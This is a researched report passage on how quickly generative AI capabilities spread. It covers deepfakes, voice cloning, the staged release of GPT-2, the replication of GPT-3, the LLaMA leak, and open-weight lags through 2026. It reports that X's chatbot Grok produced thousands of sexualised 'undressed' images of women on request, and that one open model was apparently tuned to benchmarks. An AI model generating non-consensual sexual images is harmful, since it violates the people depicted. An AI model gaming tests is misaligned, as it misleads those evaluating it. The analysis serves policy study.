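Voice cloning took much longer to reach the public. Adobe demonstrated its VoCo program in November 2016. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) explains that it needed about 20 minutes of someone's speech, after which a user could type any sentence and hear it in that person's voice. Adobe called VoCo a research project and never released it. The Canadian start-up Lyrebird demonstrated rougher voice cloning five months later. In June 2019 Corentin Jemine, a master's student in Belgium, published a free program that used a method Google had described the year before and needed only a few seconds of speech. Installing it took some technical skill, and the results were often unconvincing. Mass use began in January 2023, when the start-up ElevenLabs opened a website where anyone could clone a voice. Within days people were using it to make fake recordings of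 celebrities reading out abuse.

OpenAI already had a comparable system, Voice Engine, which needed a 15-second sample. The company developed it in late 2022 and previewed it in March 2024, but held it back because of "the potential for synthetic voice misuse" (quoted in FlowingData, 2024). In *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, OpenAI adds that it wanted to encourage phasing out voices as passwords. The start-up Coqui had released XTTS-v2, a voice-cloning model that anyone could download, in November 2023. The open-release lag was therefore about a year from Voice Engine's development, and negative from its announcement, which came four months after XTTS-v2. How closely XTTS-v2 matched Voice Engine is unclear, because outsiders could not test OpenAI's system freely.

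The starting point for images is DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022 and offered only through its own service. It is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture that fits a written description. Google described a similar model, Imagen, seven weeks later and also withheld its weights. In August, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion. By late September, when OpenAI dropped its waiting list, more than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2.

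OpenAI's video generator, Sora, took longer to match. OpenAI showed clips of up to a minute in February 2024, and the Chinese company Kuaishou opened a rival, Kling, that June. Tencent released the weights of its generator, HunyuanVideo, on 3 December, six days before OpenAI let paying customers use Sora. HunyuanVideo's clips looked comparable to Sora's but lasted only about five seconds, and at first it needed a data-centre chip. In February 2025, about a year after Sora was first shown, Alibaba released Wan 2.1, which included a smaller version that let people make short clips at home on a gaming graphics card.

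Closed video models have since improved. Google's Veo 3 added matching sound in May 2025, and Lightricks released the weights of LTX-2, which also generates sound, in January 2026. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that the leading closed systems approach broadcast quality, and that some fakes they saw online looked entirely indistinguishable from real video.

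| Medium | First demonstration | Replication lag | Open-release lag | Mass-use lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered faces in video | Face2Face, June 2016 | 17 months, to a similar result | At most 18 months | 21 months |
| Invented faces | StyleGAN, December 2018 | Unknown | 2 months | At most a year |
| Cloned voices | VoCo, November 2016 | 5 months, at lower quality | 2 years 7 months | 6 years 2 months |
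| Images from text | DALL-E 2, April 2022 | 7 weeks | 4½ months | Less than 6 months |
| Video from text | Sora, February 2024 | 4 months | 9½ months, for short clips | At most 20 months |

The mass-use dates are the least certain. The date for altered faces is based on FakeApp's downloads, and the date for video on those of OpenAI's Sora app, which passed a million within five days of its launch in autumn 2025. The replication dates are also rough, because most of the companies published selected examples rather than their models.

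### Who uses the tools, and on whom

The best count of deepfake tools comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study. It found 34,439 model variants labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Most were LoRA adapters, small add-on files that let an existing model generate images of a new subject. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures of a person, about 15 minutes and a powerful consumer graphics card.

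In a closer study of about 2,000 deepfake variants on Civitai and the larger model-sharing site Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the open image model Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

Only 2,804 people had uploaded these variants, and one of them had uploaded 975. A few thousand people with some skill supplied a much larger number who only had to download a file. The count does not show how many images people made or how many were sexual. Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to tag their variants vaguely. 14.5% of the variants were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude".

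"Nudify" services require even less skill. The user uploads a photograph of a clothed person and the service returns a fake nude. According to Ding and colleagues, an early service called DeepNude had more than 95,000 active users in 2019 and could generate only women's bodies because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. By September 2023, thirteen months after Stable Diffusion's release, 34 such services were attracting over 24 million visitors a month, according to figures from the research company Graphika that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Ordinary people were by then at risk. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

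Figures for child abuse material have risen even faster. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 realistic AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. That is a rise of 26,362%, but the percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so low. The timing fits the release of capable open video models. In the United States, the national centre for missing children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, but these include other kinds of exploitation, such as written guides to grooming.

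Fraud is harder to count, because victims often cannot tell whether a voice on the phone was cloned. In the best-known case, in early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The case shows what skilled criminals can do, but it is weak evidence of how common such fraud is.

### The political harm predicted in 2018

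Much of the alarm in 2018 was about fake videos of politicians, which commentators feared would deceive voters or make people stop trusting real recordings. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) calls these fears "a damp squib". It says the fake videos of presidents Zelensky and Putin were too crude to look like serious attempts at deception, and that the most convincing deepfakes, of Tom Cruise, relied on a skilled impersonator.

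Political fakes have since become more convincing. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. But Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. This is weak evidence that political deepfakes are rare, because it covers only the fakes caught on one company's platforms, but it is better evidence that they had not displaced older kinds of misinformation.

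A fake speech probably has to be of higher quality than a sexual deepfake to do harm, because it has to convince people who can check it against other reports. A sexual deepfake humiliates its subject even if every viewer knows it is false, so the rough face swaps of 2017 were already good enough. Politicians have suffered this kind of abuse too. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women, as Ding and colleagues report.

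### Did withholding the models delay misuse?

OpenAI's restrictions on DALL-E 2 seem to have limited abuse of that model. The company removed explicit pictures from the training data, blocked celebrities' names and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some explicit images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to abuse particular people. Stable Diffusion then made the capability widely available, so OpenAI's caution delayed its spread by at most four and a half months.

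Stability AI built a filter for explicit images into Stable Diffusion, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. The training data also contained pornography and some child abuse material. In November 2022 the company released version 2.0, trained on filtered data. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexual variants of the first version on Civitai and only 186 of the second.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of filtering, because hardly anyone built on version 2 for any purpose. The ratio of sexual to other variants was 0.49 for the first version and 0.20 for the second, which implies about 76,000 and 900 non-sexual variants respectively. Filtering may have made the model less useful for abuse, but it also helped drive users away, and they could keep using the first version. Stability AI's next major model, SDXL, had the highest ratio of the three, 0.69.

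Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful after one unsafe model becomes available. They compare deepfakes with online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14% even though determined users could still find free copies. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill, so small obstacles could stop many of them. The analogy is plausible for people who use nudify websites but weaker for those who already have an unsafe model on their own computers.

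Withholding had less effect on the spread of voice cloning. ElevenLabs had been selling it for more than a year when OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, so criminals did not need OpenAI's version. Adobe may have achieved a longer delay, since nothing as easy to use as VoCo was widely available for years afterward. It is unclear whether Adobe shelved VoCo because of the risks or for commercial reasons.

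Keeping a model closed also does not prevent misuse that its owner permits. By November 2025 users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and in late December this became widespread. At the peak in January Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. X's owner could restrict Grok afterwards, which nobody can do to Stable Diffusion, but Grok had already made the capability available to millions of people who had never downloaded a model.

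### Laws against publishing, making and hosting

Most laws target what people do with the tools. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not ban the software or the private creation of images of adults, so it applies only when someone publishes or threatens to publish an image. In England and Wales, creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent has been a crime since February 2026.

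A few laws target the developers of deepfake tools. Under an Arkansas law of April 2025, the state's attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator that lacked "reasonable safeguards" against deepfakes. This could influence whether a company filters its next model, but it could not change how models already on people's computers behave.

Pressure on hosts and their suppliers has had quick results. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. The same month Civitai, facing new regulations and pressure from payment processors, banned models of real people. Users re-uploaded over 5,000 archived copies to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite complaints. The re-uploaded models equal about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made most of the models harder to find.

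## GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA: withheld, copied and leaked language models

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, three years before it restricted DALL-E 2. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write text of its own. OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Over the next four years, OpenAI and Meta tried several ways of limiting access to such models. Outsiders matched GPT-2 within months and obtained Meta's LLaMA within a week, but nearly three years passed before anyone could download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

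### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. When its researchers gave the model two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story and added a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. Getting a good passage often took several tries, but no earlier model had written so coherently.

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Models with more parameters (weights) tend to write better, so OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2, starting with the smallest. It hoped this would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021).

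Shevlane recounts in *Artefacts of Intelligence* that OpenAI promised in its February announcement only to discuss the strategy again in six months, and first called it a staged release in May.

| 2019 | OpenAI's release | Comparable models from others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Grover, 1.5 billion, about $25,000 to train |
| August | 774 million | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion, about $50,000 |
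| September | | Salesforce's CTRL, 1.6 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | |

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover to study machine-written fake news. It was as large as the full GPT-2 and wrote believable news articles more reliably, because it was trained on news. The researchers too released their model gradually and gave other researchers early access. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

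Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their replication, OpenGPT-2, on 22 August, partly to show that students could make such a model. They used free cloud computing from Google. The replication lag for GPT-2 was three and a half months if Grover counts as a match, and the open-release lag was six months. OpenAI held back the full model for nine months, but anyone could download a similar model for the last two and a half.

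Shevlane argues that staged release depended on other laboratories holding back too, which was hard to arrange because many of them could afford to train a model like GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI was also "largely unable" to find out how attempts to copy GPT-2 were going.

### What the nine months achieved

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing code to act on these ideas. It acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals were much harder to observe, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

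OpenGPT-2, a similar model, was available from late August, and in November OpenAI still reported no significant misuse. Releasing the full GPT-2 earlier would therefore probably have caused little trouble, so the lack of reported misuse does not show that withholding the model prevented it. But less than three months of monitoring public forums is weak evidence, especially about actors OpenAI could not observe.

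The last stage of the delay probably mattered least, because the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released by August could write fake news stories that, at their best, were about as convincing as the full model's. In an experiment at Cornell University, researchers picked the most readable of GPT-2's stories and asked people to judge them. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the August version and the full model, which was similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles.

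The most measurable benefit was better detection. In May OpenAI published sample text from all four versions, so researchers could train detectors on the full model's writing before anyone outside the company could run it. This helped because detectors trained on text from small models did worse on text from large ones. By November OpenAI had a detector that was about 95% accurate on a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts.

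That accuracy would still be too low for most websites. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 machine-written posts, but also 495 written by people. Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to keep relying on other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

OpenAI concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skill. Its value therefore depends on how much of the harm those people cause. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably cause more than 99% of the harm, and that they can get such models anyway. Sexual deepfakes are a counterexample, since much of the harm comes from people who can only use tools that others have made easy to use. The argument is more plausible for state propaganda, because a government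 can afford to train its own model.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, and training it took roughly a hundred times as much computation as training GPT-2. This time OpenAI released no weights, not even for smaller versions, and let people use the model only through its own service.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines how GPT-3's capabilities spread, using nine models including GPT-3. DeepMind was the first to train a better model. It was already building larger language models when GPT-3 appeared, and it finished the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December 2020. Gopher set new records on 100 tasks, 81% of those on which DeepMind compared it with earlier models.

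DeepMind announced Gopher a year after finishing it. Cottier estimates that it could have published nine months sooner, and that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner. If so, OpenAI had GPT-3 by January 2020, and the seven-month replication lag is at least ten months when measured from one working model to the next. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

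The first publicly known models comparable to GPT-3 came from South Korea and Israel. Naver announced a Korean-language model of similar size in May 2021, and the start-up AI21 Labs announced an English one that August. Neither company released the weights.

In May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, Meta published OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate it. On 14 tests given to both models, OPT-175B scored about 2% worse on average, just close enough to meet Cottier's definition of a replication. He later accepted that it was very likely much weaker overall, as people who had used both models had complained. Openly replicating GPT-3 therefore took longer than 23 months if a replica has to be as useful as the original.

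Researchers had to apply for OPT-175B's weights, although Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of them could qualify. In July 2022, an international group published BLOOM, the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. French research agencies paid for the computing time. BLOOM too was weaker than GPT-3.

Running BLOOM was cheap compared with training it. Cottier calculates that one copy could generate 150 million English words in a day on $240 of rented computing, while the same amount of text from GPT-3 cost $4,000 through OpenAI's service. But setting up BLOOM would take a top computer science graduate about three months, whereas using OpenAI's service took almost no skill. A propagandist with a small budget and no engineers was therefore better off using OpenAI's service, as long as OpenAI did not detect the propaganda.

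### What it cost to copy GPT-3

Meta spent far less on OPT-175B than OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. The ranges in the table are Cottier's 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
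| Time to a trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The totals are rougher than the final-run figures because they rely on a guess that a whole project needs about three times as much computing as its final run.

Better hardware and better use of it explain most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of that run. Meta's chips had 2.5 times the top speed of OpenAI's and cost about the same to rent. Meta also reported using 47% of that speed, against 21% for OpenAI, a further 2.2-fold gain. Together, these differences gave Meta about 5.6 times as much computation per dollar. Other companies had also published free software for training very large models since GPT-3, which Meta could use.

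Cottier distinguishes three main routes by which models like GPT-3 spread:

- In replication, a developer trains a new model with the same design and gets nearly the same performance.
- In incremental research, a developer changes the method slightly and gets a model that is at least comparable. Gopher is an example.
- In open publication, a developer makes the model itself available to others.

Before OPT-175B, nearly all the spread came from incremental research. Cottier found nine models developed this way, none with widely available weights. Developers had good reason to prefer incremental research, since a model that does something new attracts more attention than a copy. After OPT-175B, more people had access to such a model through publication than had ever built one.

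The main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was computing power. Cottier estimates that a typical project spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, though the true ratio could be from 3 to 81. The second obstacle was expertise, because training a model across hundreds of chips often fails in ways that only experienced engineers can fix, and a more skilled team wastes less computing. Four people with two years' experience between them could probably have replicated GPT-3 with about $10 million for computing, but only the best three to seven laboratories could have done it with $2 million.

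Ideas and data were much smaller obstacles, because OpenAI had published its method. Knowing the training settings saves a copier roughly 8% of the computing. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model like GPT-3 had come from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one. That finding covers only two years and one kind of model, and he warns that many of his estimates could be wrong by a large factor.

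### Could others have done it sooner?

A lag shows how hard a model is to copy only if others are trying to copy it. Google had the money, engineers and chips to match GPT-3 before OpenAI built it, but according to Cottier, it had not realized how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. Google did not publish its first model clearly better than GPT-3, PaLM, until April 2022, and most of that delay reflects its priorities.

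Leahy and other volunteers founded EleutherAI in July 2020 to make a public copy of GPT-3, as Phang, Bradley and colleagues recall in *EleutherAI* (2022). Most of the volunteers were programmers and hobbyists from outside academic AI research. They released models with up to 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, one with 6 billion that June, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Cottier counts GPT-NeoX-20B as a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3 because it was clearly worse.

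EleutherAI's own account suggests that a lack of hardware, rather than choice, kept it from matching GPT-3 in 2021. The volunteers wanted to train a bigger model, and in January the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to provide enough chips for one of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave asked for no money because it wanted the weights to be public. EleutherAI (2021) reports that its code could soon handle 175 billion parameters, but a global chip shortage delayed the hardware.

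The objection is stronger for the months after GPT-NeoX-20B. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers had been building their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if trained on about four times as much text as GPT-3 was. This would take a third of GPT-3's computation, or about twice what EleutherAI had just used for GPT-NeoX-20B.

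EleutherAI did not try it. Several of its leaders had left for other jobs, and EleutherAI writes that once other groups were releasing large models, it felt free to study those instead of building its own. A group with a stronger motive, such as a government that could not buy access to GPT-3, might have continued. The lag for GPT-3 therefore reflects what developers found worthwhile more than how fast a determined developer could have moved.

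### The LLaMA leak

Meta used DeepMind's finding in LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, which it announced on 24 February 2023. By Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tasks. A common approximation for the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

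- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations
- LLaMA-13B: 6 × 13 billion × 1,000 billion ≈ 0.8 × 10²³ operations

LLaMA-13B took a quarter as much computation to train as GPT-3 and was small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, whereas GPT-3 needed several.

Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. People copied them through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central website to shut down. Meta had some copies removed from other sites but could not recall the rest. Within another week, a programmer was running the smallest version on a laptop.

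Approving many researchers for access made a leak likely even if nearly all of them were trustworthy. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that sharing a model with more partners makes premature release more likely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that Stable Diffusion's weights had also leaked, 12 days after its developer first offered the model through a hosted service.

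Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. Less than three months after he finished it, a leak gave the public what was probably the first downloadable model clearly better than the original GPT-3. GPT-3's open-release lag, counted to the date of that leak, was 33 months. Mass use had come sooner, after 30 months, when OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT in November 2022, running on an improved relative of GPT-3.

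The leak gave people who could not have built such a model themselves access to one sooner. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, which anyone could download and use for most commercial purposes.

### Alpaca's cheap imitation

LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions, which OpenAI had trained its own models to do. On 13 March 2023 a team at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that had learned to follow instructions through distillation. The team started with 175 tasks written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT, to generate 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these took three hours and cost less than $100.

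In a blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because the judges were five of Alpaca's makers and most of the tasks were short. Later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's confident style but remained much worse at getting facts right.

Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline, citing the cost and the model's tendency to make things up. It left the examples and training code online, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could make their own Alpaca. OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' answers to develop competing models, but OpenAI had no control over people who downloaded the answers Stanford had collected.

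## From GPT-4 to 2026: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the first open-weight model to match it came out sixteen months later. Since then, open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed models by a shorter gap of two to ten months, depending on the test, but they have not yet caught up in every area.

### Turning scores into months

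Test scores alone are a poor measure of the gap. On 30 April 2026 the best open-weight models scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Six points could be a month's progress or a year's. Researchers therefore convert the difference into time:

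1. Take an open model's score on the day its weights became public.
2. Find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high.
3. Subtract the dates.

The gap is the horizontal distance between the open and closed curves on a chart of scores against dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open model since.

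The best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The 93 days are a calendar lag, not an estimate of how long open models will take to reach 368, which nobody can know until one does.

The first open model to match an older closed model can arrive long after it and still be close to the frontier. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the first open model to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. But Raschka puts it only 71 days behind at its release, because it scored as well as a closed model from May 2024, evidently GPT-4o. The 16-month figure is the open-release lag for a fixed capability, which is what matters to someone worried about what GPT-4 in particular could do. The 71-day figure shows how close Meta had come to the frontier.

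### Lags since GPT-4

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of tests for each period since 2022, because older tests become too easy to show differences between the leading models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates gaps from the Intelligence Index for the 23 open models that were the best available when they came out. The table combines both sets of results with Raschka's.

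| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Lag | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | WeirdML |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | Progress Index |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | Cloutier and colleagues' tests |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues' tests |
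| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months | Intelligence Index |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.1 months | Progress Index |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2.1 months | Progress Index |

The second row is disputed. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first prominent "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model 130 days later. R1 scored 12 points below o1 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues used, and the gap closed only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. On WeirdML, open models had still not caught up with o1 after eleven months.

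Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each period. That conclusion rests on only three periods and depends on which closed model starts each one. They start the latest period with Opus 4.5, which open models matched in 4.8 months, down from 8.5 months in the previous period. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it, so starting with GPT-5.2 would make the improvement much smaller.

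The research group Epoch AI averages the gap over time, which avoids having to choose pairs of models to compare. For each day in a period, it takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. In October 2025 it reported an average gap of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months, or 8 points.

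"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of them. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average lag for 2026 rises from four months to six.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag, 4.4 months, using data on how long a task AI models can complete. It estimates that the length of task closed models can complete with about 50% success doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

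Whether the gap is shrinking depends on the test. On the Intelligence Index, it fell from 9.8 months when DeepSeek V3 was released in December 2024 to 2.2 months when DeepSeek V4 Pro was released in April 2026. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated that trend to a gap of zero on the date in its title. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on the related Progress Index.

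A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. At the time of the study, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index. *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier* reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks whose questions developers could not have trained on.

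Moonshot's Kimi K3 has an even wider range. After Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag on two general indexes and got very different answers.

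| Test | How far Kimi K3 trailed closed models |
|---|---|
| Front-end coding, judged by people | Not at all; it came first |
| Cloutier and colleagues' tests | Not at all; it scored above Claude Fable 5 |
| Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Progress Index | 3.1 months |
| ECI, from early results | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |

The first reason for such differences is what the tests cover. According to scaling01, tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Moonshot's models are strong at both. The ECI assumes that a model with capability C scores 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))) on a benchmark with difficulty D, where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI fits all these values at once instead of choosing weights by hand, so success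 on a hard test counts for more than success on an easy one.

An index also hides differences between skills. Open models trailed by about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On hacking tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* separately found lags of four to seven months.

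The second reason is that developers can prepare for public tests. The questions circulate online and get into training data, and a company can train its model on tasks that closely resemble them. All developers have an incentive to do this, but Epoch AI suspects that those with open models do it more. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found Kimi K3 brittle in a way that suggested Moonshot had tuned it to benchmarks at the expense of other work. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although K3 beat it on their tests.

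Private tests probably make the gap look larger than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through a hosting company other than the developer, and that company's mistakes can lower the models' scores. Closed developers have also had access to some of the questions in some private tests. The figure for private tests is still the better guide to unfamiliar work, because developers may have practised for the public ones.

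The third reason, which affects every estimate, is that researchers can only test closed models they have access to, and companies often have better ones they have not released. Cloutier and colleagues write that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Measured from the end of training, open-weight models took about 23 months to match GPT-4, rather than 16.

The measured lag depends heavily on the starting date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed its score on the Progress Index by 4 November, 148 days later. But scaling01 estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and did not release generally, was about as capable as Fable 5. The lag would be 211 days counted from that announcement, or 253 days counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got a version of Mythos Preview.

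These figures would be lower if another open model had reached the same level before November, or if Moonshot had K3.1 Pro working long before publishing it, although American companies probably spend longer on safety testing. In July, scaling01 had projected from the ECI trend that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, a lag of eleven months. On the Progress Index they took at most seven months, but Chinese models have generally done better on that index than on the ECI.

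### Why followers keep catching up

Pilz and colleagues' access and performance effects explain how open models can keep improving without overtaking closed ones. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper over time, and the performance effect is that the leaders' money also buys better models. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training a model with some new ability costs $100 million today and that the cost falls to a quarter of its previous level each year.

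| Developer | Budget | Time until it can afford the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company | $100 million | Now |
| Smaller company | $10 million | 20 months |
| Research group | $1 million | 40 months |

After 20 months, the smaller company can build today's best model. By then, the leading company's $100 million buys what would cost $1 billion today, so the smaller company is still 20 months behind. In this simple model, the lag in years is the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. Here that is log 10 / log 4, or 1.66 years. The lag stays the same as long as the budget ratio does. If the leading company quadruples its budget and the smaller one cannot, the lag eventually grows by a year.

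The largest companies have raised their budgets much faster than others. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021. They add that these companies can afford the best researchers and no longer publish many of their methods, so followers do not get every efficiency gain immediately. Both trends should have widened the gap.

Yet some open models have followed much more closely than this arithmetic predicts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI, against GPT-5's 150. Even if efficiency had improved fourfold a year, a developer with an eleventh of the computing power should have needed about 21 months to match GPT-5.

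The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative" and the scores' margins of error are larger than the difference between them. But only a very large error would turn 21 months into six, so Moonshot must have had some other advantage.

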